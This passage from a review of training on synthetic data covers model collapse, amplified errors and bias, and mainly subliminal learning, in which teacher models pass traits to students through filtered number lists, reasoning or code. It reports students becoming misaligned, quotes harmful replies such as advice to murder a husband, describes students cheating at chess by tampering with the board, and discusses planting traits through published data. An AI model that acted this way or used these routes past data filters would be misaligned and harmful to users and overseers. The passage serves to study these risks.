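The scores ranked collections by how contaminated they were, and they worked nearly as well on text from generator families not used in calibration. False alarms are a particular concern with legal documents, medical notes and computer code, which are naturally repetitive. A simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended, though better calibration brought the rate close to the target.

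It is less clear that removing the flagged text helps. In a fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from the contamination, so filtering had no lost accuracy to recover. Removing more text than was synthetic risked discarding useful human writing. The experiments were small, used only English and included no synthetic text from models trained over several generations, so they cannot show whether the method would prevent model collapse.

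A more basic problem is that such a score estimates how much of the text is synthetic, not how useful it is. A strict filter might therefore keep human-written spam and remove the kind of rewritten pages that sped up training in Meta's study.

Xie and Hu review other countermeasures. Developers can preserve enough real data, use settings that generate more varied text, or adjust the training method to reduce errors. They can also filter out text that carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, but only some generators add one. Xie and Hu recommend watching for early signs of trouble, such as fewer distinct word sequences and worse results on rare subjects, which may appear while results on common ones are still improving. They also warn that filtering by meaning does not stop a student model from acquiring hidden traits, such as the preference for owls described in a later section.

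## Errors and biases that grow: code, facts and biographies

A training loop can spread mistakes as well as lose rare items. When a model gets something wrong, its error becomes a training example for the next model. Error amplification is the growth of mistakes and biases through this process.

How far an error spreads depends on whether anyone corrects it. Suppose that a hypothetical dataset starts without errors and that each generation turns 2% of the correct items into wrong ones. If nobody corrects anything, the share of wrong items after *t* generations is 1 − 0.98^*t*, or about 18% after ten. If a check at the end of each generation instead corrects half of all the errors, old and new, an error rate of *e* becomes ½ × (*e* + 0.02 × (1 − *e*)) after one generation, and over time the rate settles just below 2%.

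| New errors per generation | Errors corrected | Wrong after 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 1% | None | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | A tenth | 1.8% | 11% | 15% |
| 2% | Half | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Halving the rate of new errors only slows their accumulation, whereas correcting even a tenth of all errors in each generation limits how many can accumulate. This calculation assumes that the check works as well in the fiftieth generation as in the first, which may not be true if the model that makes the errors also does the checking.

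### Code models that score their own programs

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) tested this with four open models that write code: SantaCoder, StarCoder2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Code Llama-7B. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts. The researchers selected 5,000 of the programs and fine-tuned the model on them for 3,000 steps to produce the next model.

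They compared five ways of selecting the programs, two of which used the model itself. One kept the quarter of 20,000 programs that were most predictable to the model. The other prompted the model to rate each program "good" or "bad" and kept the quarter with the highest probability of "good" relative to "bad".

The researchers then measured how many short Python tasks each model solved at the first attempt on two standard benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which run tests on every program. Before the loop, the four models solved an average of 27.6% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 43.9% of the MBPP+ tasks. Their averages after five rounds were:

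| Check | Programs kept for training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Compilation | Those without syntax errors | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Fixed rules | Those that are long enough and not too repetitive | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Model's perplexity | The most predictable quarter | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Model's verdict | The quarter rated most likely to be good | 12.7% | 8.6% |

Every model ended far below its starting score, whichever check was used. Qwen2.5-Coder fell furthest. Without a check, its score dropped from 37% to 4% on HumanEval+ and from 24% to zero on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems.

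Song and colleagues conclude that models deteriorate fastest without a check, that external checks slow the decline, and that self-review looks effective at first but later stops working. The averages do not support such a clear ranking. On MBPP+, the unchecked models did best, and on HumanEval+, three of the four models did best with self-review. The differences are also small. Of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+, StarCoder2 solved 20 with self-review and 17 without any check.

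Results also seem to vary a lot from run to run. In one test, the researchers randomly reversed some of an external check's decisions. With 5% reversed, the model kept 4% of its original HumanEval score, but with 20% reversed it kept 26%. The extra mistakes are unlikely to have helped, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

The paper's mathematical argument about self-review is stronger than its ranking. If a model gives the same score to every program it is likely to write, selecting programs by that score leaves their proportions unchanged, so the check has no effect. The researchers call this the "rubber-stamp regime", but the evidence that their models reached it is mixed. The share of programs that passed the perplexity check rose from 17% to 24% for SantaCoder but stayed at 24% for StarCoder2. The researchers also report that the models' verdicts became more favourable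 as their programs got worse, but the pass rate cannot confirm this because that check always kept exactly a quarter of the programs.

The paper calls the compilation check and the fixed rules "human gates", although no person reviewed any code. They are external because their standards do not change with the model, but they examine only the form of a program. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer. When the researchers ran 500 of the generated programs, 88% passed a lenient execution test after the first round with the compilation check, and 89% after the tenth. This test also passed programs that had stopped because a software library was missing. The check kept programs compiling, but only about 12% in the first round and 11% in the tenth ran without any error.

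Adding real data did not prevent the decline either. The researchers added 250 new, verified examples to each round of a training loop that already discarded programs that failed to run. The model ended with 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when they added nothing. In the OPT-125m experiment, by contrast, a 10% share of original text had prevented most of the damage.

*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that, under certain conditions, a model can prevent collapse by filtering its outputs with its own confidence scores, even if all the training data are synthetic. But the perplexity check, which works in a similar way, did not stop the decline in any of the four code models, presumably because their confidence was too weakly related to whether the code was correct. Feng and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2024, when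 their eigenvalue model's own probabilities did not identify its accurate answers, so a developer could have foreseen that this kind of check might fail.

Ordinary coding benchmarks would have shown the damage after a single round, when the unchecked models' average score on HumanEval+ fell from 27.6% to 17.5%. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen an improvement. StarCoder2's loss fell from 0.20 to 0.10 over the five rounds, while its benchmark scores kept falling.

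This early drop also makes the cause less certain. More than half of the total decline on HumanEval+ came in the first round, before errors could build up over several generations. None of the five conditions included retraining on human-written code, so some of the damage may have come from intensive fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### Fluent answers with the wrong facts

A computer can test a program by running it, but most factual statements have no such test. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can lose facts while still writing well. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that already follows instructions, and 8,000 blocks of text from WikiText-2. In each of more than ten generations, the model continued some of the blocks, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a dataset that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic.

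To test factual knowledge, they took 100 questions from each of five subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The subjects were global facts, world religions, geography, American history and world history. They describe three stages of decline:

- **Knowledge preservation:** The model follows the instructions and its answers remain reliable.
- **Knowledge collapse:** It still answers in the right format, often with high confidence, but more of the answers are wrong.
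- **Instruction-following collapse:** Its answers become incoherent, and accuracy falls to 28% or less, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The second stage began late in the run with 25% synthetic text, around the middle with 50%, and early with 100%. Only the model trained entirely on synthetic text reached the third stage.

One question was about what two groups in ancient India, the kshatriyas and the shramanas, had jointly opposed. The correct answer is Brahminic orthodoxy. In the half-synthetic run, the first-generation model gave this answer with a probability of 95%, but by the eleventh generation, the model gave a wrong answer, "legalistic asceticism", with a probability of 98%. The fully synthetic run ended in gibberish. The original Gemma model had also answered wrongly, with a probability of 77%, so although the example illustrates confident error well, it does not show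 the steady loss of knowledge the model had at the start.

The researchers put the American history questions to the half-synthetic models in three formats, and the format also affected the results. When they asked for a short answer, accuracy stayed above the guessing level until about the eighth generation. When they included sample questions and answers in the prompt, accuracy had collapsed by the sixth. The models were the same, so at least part of the measured decline came from difficulty with the prompt and not from missing facts.

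*ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a test that avoids this difficulty. It gives a model the start of a passage and compares the probabilities the model assigns to a true and a false continuation. For example, the true continuation says that an album was the metal band Slayer's second collaboration with the producer Rick Rubin, and the false one says it was the first. Both are equally fluent, and the model has no instructions to follow, so the comparison separates knowledge of the fact from writing ability.

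Keisha and colleagues also ran the loop on Wikipedia text about a single subject, world religions, and compared the results with those from an equal amount of general text. Accuracy on the world religions questions fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation with the specialised text and by 0.84 points with the general text. Over ten generations, these rates would add up to losses of about half a point and eight points.

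The researchers measured the fifteenfold improvement only on the specialised model's own subject, so that model may have lost as much knowledge of geography or history as the other one. The test had only 100 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about ten points, so the trend over many generations is more informative than any single result.

The researchers warn that conventional quality measures miss the second stage. Someone reading the outputs would probably miss it too, because the text still looks competent. Perplexity was more useful than they suggest, reaching 170 in the run with general text, compared with 35 in the specialised run. A developer who tracked it would have known that something was wrong, but would have had to test the model on questions with known answers to discover that it was losing facts.

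Developers could in principle have foreseen that models would lose facts, because this training rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not the text is true. The timing was much harder to predict because it depended on the share of synthetic text, the subject and even the wording of the test.

### When feedback amplifies a bias

Bias can be harder to notice than a factual error, because each output may be plausible even when the overall proportions are wrong. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses how such proportions change when a model's outputs are added to its training data.

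They give the example of photographs of women in healthcare, in which nothing shows whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. If two thirds of the women are nurses, a program that always chooses the most likely label will label them all as nurses. If people post the labelled photographs online and the next program learns from them, its data will contain too many women labelled as nurses. If the program labels half of the new photographs in each round and people label the rest correctly, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% towards 83%.

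A program could instead label a random two thirds of the women as nurses, which would keep the proportions stable. But it would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the program that labels them all as nurses. A developer who picked the more accurate program would therefore pick the one that amplifies the bias.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the amplification can stay bounded. In each round of their loop, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*, and all the older data remain. Suppose that the bias of a newly trained model's outputs never differs from the bias in its training data by more than δ. Then, however long the loop runs, the model's bias differs from that of the original human data by at most:

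δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

If people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they label a tenth, it is 10δ, so a model that adds up to one percentage point of bias in each round could end up at most ten points from the original. If people label none, the formula gives no limit. Unlike the check in the opening illustration, which removed errors from the data, new human labels only dilute the biased ones, but a steady supply still limits the bias. This limit is a worst case, and the actual change may be much smaller.

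δ depends largely on how the model chooses its outputs. Random sampling keeps it small, while always choosing the most likely output can make it large. The researchers' experiments fitted this pattern. Feedback greatly increased gender bias in a system that labels people's roles in photographs, but bias stayed stable in a simpler image classification task. In text generation, toxic language and repetition increased, and random sampling was much more stable than beam search.

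According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers had already started watermarking the output of their translation system because they worried that it would learn from its own translations online.

### Generated biographies and the gender gap

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether language models amplify the association between gender and occupation. They took 27,752 biographies, divided equally among 28 occupations, from Bias in Bios, a collection of real professional biographies labelled by gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on these biographies and then on synthetic ones for five rounds.

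The researchers generated the synthetic biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote about half of the resulting text. In the other, it read three real biographies and wrote a new one for the same occupation. They also compared training the same model in every round with restarting from an earlier version each time and using the latest model only to write the biographies. As a control, they repeatedly trained another copy on the human biographies alone.

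To measure bias, they gave each model about 19,600 real biographies that it had not seen in training and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and a related one. For an attorney, the alternative was a paralegal, and for a nurse it was a physician. They calculated the difference between the model's accuracy on men's and women's biographies for each occupation, then combined the 28 differences into one gap by taking the square root of their average square. The table shows this gap in percentage points after each additional round of training:

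| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued biographies, same model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued biographies, restarted model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies, same model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
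| New biographies, restarted model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap rose in the first round in all four synthetic settings but fell slightly with human text, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase. After five rounds, the gap was still about five or six points above its starting value in three of the four settings.

Some stereotypes became much stronger as the same model kept training on continued biographies. At first it recognised female nurses 9 points more often than male nurses, and later 43 points more often. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 points to 49, so the model mistook female attorneys for paralegals far more often than male attorneys.

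In the same setting, the gender gap widened in 20 occupations, narrowed in seven and stayed at zero for photographers. For rappers, it narrowed from 15 points to 5, and for pastors it barely changed, from 44 to 42. For fashion models, it went from 7 points in favour of men to 19 in favour of women after one round, and ended at 24 in favour of men. Changes like this look more like noise than steady amplification.

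Other measures of bias also gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs tests how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a similar one without the stereotype, with 50% meaning no preference. In the setting where the occupational gap grew most, this share fell from 57.8% to 55.6%, a slight improvement. The score on another measure, SoFA, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. A further measure was how much more predictable one gender's biographies were to the model than the other's. This difference grew by nearly the same amount with human text as with synthetic text, so the synthetic data probably did not cause most of the growth.

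In the setting where the model kept training on entirely new biographies, the overall gap returned almost to its starting value, reaching 13.5 points after five rounds. This was hardly a success, because the model's MMLU score had fallen to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and its accuracy on occupations had dropped from 80% to 72%. A gap in accuracy can shrink because a model treats people more equally or because it has become worse for everyone.

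The human control makes it possible to judge whether general quality measures would have revealed the bias. The table compares models that kept training for five rounds in total, the first always on human text:

| Data in the other four rounds | Perplexity on latest training data | MMLU score | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 12.0 | 34.6% | 12.6 |
| Continued biographies | 11.5 | 33.8% | 20.4 |
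| New biographies | 11.5 | 26.9% | 13.9 |

Perplexity had improved from 16.1 in every case, but it is a poor test here because the researchers measured it on each round's own training data. MMLU scores fell almost as far with human biographies as with continued ones. A developer comparing those two models on these measures would have found them nearly identical, although one had a much larger gender gap.

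Proskurina and colleagues describe the growing gap as an early warning because it appears before strong signs of general decline. The first round supports this, since with continued biographies the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 points while the MMLU score barely changed, from 42.1% to 42.0%. But the MMLU score fell substantially in later rounds, so the claim that general performance remained stable applies mainly to the start of the loop. The experiment also used only one small model and English biographies labelled as male or female, so larger models and other kinds of bias may behave differently.

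Developers could have foreseen that the gap might grow, because the risk of feedback amplifying gender bias had been publicly known since at least 2022. They could not easily have predicted which occupations would change most. The gap for filmmakers grew from 3 points to 29 when the same model kept training on continued biographies, but it ended below 5 points in both settings where the researchers restarted the model. Comparing men's and women's biographies would have shown the overall increase after a single round, but developers would have needed labelled biographies and a reason to compare them.

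## A preference for owls passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model began to name owls as its favourite animal after training on lists of numbers from another model that had been instructed to love owls. This is more surprising than a model linking jobs with genders after training on biographies, because biographies mention both, while the lists contained nothing about animals. *Nature* published the research in April 2026.

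In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. Here, a "preference" for owls means only that the student names owls in its answers more often than it did before.

### The owl experiment

The researchers gave the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's question. It began: "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." They showed the teacher a few numbers and asked it to continue the list with up to ten more, each with at most three digits. Software discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt.

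Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran this procedure with the original code. They generated 30,000 answers from each teacher and kept 10,000 that passed the filter, so that every student trained on the same amount of data.

The original teachers and students included models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The control matters because fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change how a model talks about animals.

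### Code, reasoning and harmful answers

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or wrote out its reasoning for maths problems. In each case they removed explicit references to the trait before training the student.

The researchers also tried a misaligned teacher, one that behaves harmfully in ways its developers did not want. When the teacher generated numbers, they removed those with bad associations, such as 666. When it generated reasoning, they used a teacher that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. Students still became misaligned in both cases, while students trained on reasoning from well-behaved teachers did not.

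Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student model's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband. Another reply recommended eliminating humanity to end suffering. These examples show how bad the answers could be, but they don't show how common such answers were.

The reasoning experiment is closer to real practice than the owl experiment. Developers train models on other models' worked solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1, and often keep only those with correct answers. Filtering for correct answers would not have stopped the harmful trait from being passed on.

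### A signal that readers cannot find

Cloud and colleagues first considered whether their filters had missed some hints. They asked language models to classify the data and inspected many examples by hand, but neither method reliably revealed the trait. Showing a model the same data in its prompt, instead of training it on them, did not reliably reveal the trait either. If the numbers had contained an ordinary message about owls, a capable model should have been able to read it.

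Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish a teacher's sequences from a control model's. Given one of each, it would pick out the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A difference too slight to identify a single sequence can still affect a student trained on 10,000 of them.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the student model. Any competent model can understand a sentence in praise of owls, whichever model wrote it. But numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, changed the preferences of students based on GPT-4.1 nano and not those of students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are different models, but each could pass traits to the other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights.

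The signal does not seem to consist of a few special "owl numbers" either, at least in those models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts a control from the original research that shuffled all the numbers among a teacher's answers. The shuffled dataset contained the same numbers, but GPT-4.1 nano picked up much less of the preference from it.

### Why copying numbers can copy a trait

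Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that gives a teacher a trait also slightly changes its answers to unrelated questions. If a student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and is trained to imitate those answers, its first small training step moves it towards the teacher.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is *a*, and its number output is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher on owls raises its *a* to 1, which also raises its number output from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy only the number output. Both weights affect that output equally, so a small training step raises both, say to 0.1, and the student now has a slight preference for owls. If training continued until the student's output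 matched the teacher's, both weights would be 0.5 and the student would have half the teacher's preference.

The same weights can have different effects in a model with a different starting point. If the student's number output were *b* − *a*, copying the teacher would lower *a* and weaken the student's preference for owls.

In general, let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the change that training made to the teacher, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A training step of size η that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by about:

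step = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To find out how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = η‖*J*Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. This holds for any outputs the student copies, such as numbers, code or answers about cooking. The right-hand side is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to those outputs.

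The theorem's guarantee covers only one training step, whereas real training takes thousands, and that step can move the student a negligible amount in the teacher's direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a bigger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but many-step training may then recover a smaller fraction of the change.

The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment. It assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl teacher had the same weights as the untrained student and differed only in its prompt.

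### Digits learned from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the theory on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where the weights do change. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times and looked at what happens after the first step.

The researchers' network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on 50,000 images of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights and saw 60,000 images of random noise. It learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, so it never saw a digit or any of the teacher's digit outputs. When tested on real digits, it got 55% right on average, with a range from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

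At each step, the researchers compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The two were slightly aligned in 78% of the steps. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.0075. When the researchers removed this small shared part from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. The shared part, though very small, was therefore enough to teach the student to read digits because it was repeated over many steps.

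Removing the shared part works in an experiment but not as an everyday safeguard, because it requires knowing which trait to block. Kitkana and Arora also tried a published defence that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, then gradually loosens that constraint. It slowed the learning, but final accuracy was still 49%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains two odd features of this experiment. The spare outputs can reveal the digit skill because they depend on the same hidden layers, and each additional one reveals another aspect of those layers. Random noise works better than real pictures because it stimulates the whole network, whereas pictures of a particular kind may leave the relevant parts almost unused.

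### What carries the preference

In the owl experiment, the prompt has to do the work that changed weights do in the theorem. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that it acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations. They measured this vector as the average difference between the model's internal state with a prompt such as "You love cats" and its state with a neutral prompt. They then ran three tests, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B:

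- They cancelled the vector while the prompted teacher wrote its numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the preference.
- They removed the prompt and added only the vector. Students trained on these numbers did acquire the preference.
- They measured how training had shifted a student's internal state and found a similar vector. Undoing the shift in that direction removed over half of the effect.

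This helps to explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to an untrained Qwen model never made it name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences. It also suggests why the student needs to be the same model as the teacher. A steering vector's side effects on unrelated text differ from model to model. Adding one model's cat vector makes that model's cat-influenced numbers easier to predict, but Blank and colleagues found that it did not reliably help with another model's numbers.

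Other researchers have looked for where in the data the signal is. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that some words and numbers are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a number such as 087 more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later found that preferences still transferred without the entangled numbers. They traced the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), leaving these positions out of training mostly removes the transfer. This is compatible with the steering vector, which would cause the teachers to diverge.

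In some models, though, number frequencies carry much of the signal. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A developer could detect a shift in frequencies by counting, so the signal may be easier to find in some models than in others.

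The student sometimes picks up a preference related to the teacher's instead of the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students' preferences for similar colours rose together, and that a related colour sometimes rose more than the teacher's favourite. When the teacher prefers wolves, the student often names the wolverine, and when the teacher prefers dragonflies, the student often likes bees. A test that counts only the exact word would record these cases as failed transfers.

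### Failed replications

The effect has been much less consistent in openly available models than in OpenAI's. Cloud and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B for only a few animals, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on incidental details of training.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The rank limits how many independent changes the add-on can make to each block of weights. Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at medium ranks and not at all with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

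How often a student showed the preference also depended on its system prompt. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the default prompt used in training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the untrained model's 9%. A safety test that uses a different prompt from the one in training could therefore miss a trait that users would encounter.

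In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the main claim about LoRA was wrong. Nief's team had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher rate. When each rank was trained at its best rate, the lowest ranks transferred preferences most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

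More passes through the same data did not have the same effect. Even after 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, students with high-rank add-ons had a weaker preference for owls than after two passes through 25,800. Blank's team had generated the 10,000 sequences with shared random seeds, the practice that caused rapid repetition in Liu and Han's loops, but a fresh dataset led to similar conclusions.

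The figure for each rank comes from the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so these figures show what can happen more than what usually happens. Even so, LoRA made the preference stronger, as did explicit penalties for changing the model too much. This is awkward for careful developers, who might choose LoRA to avoid side effects because it tends to disturb a model's existing abilities less than full fine-tuning.

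In the independent replication, Van der Weijden and colleagues found large differences between models and traits. They confirmed the general effect in Qwen, but found a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Ministral, a French model. They also tested preferences for politicians, and a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved those animals.

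How the researchers scored answers may explain some of the odd results. In the animal experiments, the share of the Qwen students' replies that gave a clear answer fell from 99% to about half. Feng, Springer and colleagues noticed that many students reply "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but mention the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. They recommend testing with everyday requests as well as direct questions.

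### Students with a different starting point

The theorem shows that a shared starting point makes transfer possible, but it does not rule out transfer without one. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training histories are public, varying one thing at a time. They counted the students that were more likely to name the animal than any control student, and measured how much that probability had risen in those students.

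| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

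All six results were statistically significant, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary for transfer. But when the teacher and student were different models, the typical rise was small even among the most affected students. The strongest transfer between Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. In practice, the original finding still holds approximately, since a model passes on far more to a closely related model than to an unrelated one.

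Transfer between unrelated models is stronger when the teacher writes ordinary prose instead of numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues report that later investigation found faint traces of the preference in such prose, and that people and language models can often recognise them. This is closer to imperfect filtering than to transfer through meaningless data.

### Skills, cheating and scores

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the original study, asked whether more complicated traits can transfer too.

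Researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27% to 98%. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the researchers removed any that involved counting or spelling. A student trained on these answers counted correctly 44% of the time, compared with 27% for a control student trained on the original model's answers. When they trained only one type of layer in both teacher and student, the student reached 60%. No system prompt they tried raised accuracy above 30%.

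Steering vectors don't fully account for this. A vector trained specifically for letter counting reached 49%. When a letter occurred more than ten times, which was outside the teacher's training range, the vector failed completely, while the best student still got 11% right.

Another experiment used a chess game that a model can win only by tampering with it, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers steered a teacher to cheat and trained three students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered in random directions, cheated in at most 7%. Each student played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat much more often than any control.

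The owl students trained only on the text the teacher wrote, while the chess students also trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. In another experiment, on a mathematical task that the original model could not do at all, students learned part of the skill from such probabilities and none of it from the written text. Developers who distil their own models can use these probabilities, but a company that copies a competitor's chatbot often sees only the text.

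Traits can pass even to a student trained on none of the teacher's text. In one common method, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores each token. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment still transferred. Tang and colleagues found the same for animal preferences, but the effect shrank sharply when they excluded animal names from the scores, so much of that signal was explicit. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a preference can also pass through the marks a judge model gives a student's answers, but it found no transfer when the judge was a different model. Developers who use a model only to select training data, as in many of the checks described earlier, therefore can't assume that its preferences won't pass to the student.

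### How much this matters outside the laboratory

One objection is that the experiments are artificial, since developers have no practical reason to train a chatbot on 10,000 lists of random numbers from a single model that prefers owls. Real training sets mix many sources, which may dilute the signal, and no published case shows a preference being passed on this way in a commercial product. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how relevant their results are to production. They suggest that larger and more varied datasets could strengthen transfer, but they didn't test this. The finding that more unique data strengthen transfer is consistent with their suggestion, although all the additional data in that experiment came from the same teacher.

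Strong transfer needs a shared starting model, which makes it unlikely in some cases. A model trained from scratch on the open web should pick up little in this way from other companies' chatbots. But within a company, teacher and student are often closely related. Kitkana and Arora note that developers commonly start a student from weights derived from its teacher because this improves the result. A developer may also use one fine-tuned version of a model to write examples for the next. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that is misaligned at any stage of development could pass its misalignment on to later versions, even if developers remove every overt sign of it from the data.

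Someone could also plant a trait on purpose by publishing data that looks useful for others to train on. Oskar Hollinsworth, an engineer at the safety organisation FAR.AI who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Live Science that accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

Before July 2025, developers could hardly have foreseen that a language model would pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had given a hint in their paper on distillation, which described a student model that learned to recognise the digit 3 without ever seeing one, because the teacher's outputs for other digits contained enough information. That result was less surprising because the outputs were about digits, while lists of numbers have no obvious connection to owls.

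Developers who train a student on a close relative's output can now foresee that the student may pick up hidden traits, though not which ones. The most direct test is to compare the student with a second one trained on a neutral teacher's output, but this only works if somebody asks about the right trait. Newer methods may remove that limitation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits from the changes in a student's weights, without the training data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that data from a steered teacher push a model's weights in a direction related to the teacher's steering vector. This might eventually let developers check a dataset before they train on it.

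## Habits spread by reused outputs: ChatGPT's goblins and Grok's borrowed identity

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and each new version seemed to do it more. In *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026, OpenAI attributed the habit to a training reward that had favoured these words, and said that reusing the models' own outputs could have spread them further. Unlike the owl preference, this habit was visible in the text, and it reached the users of a commercial product.

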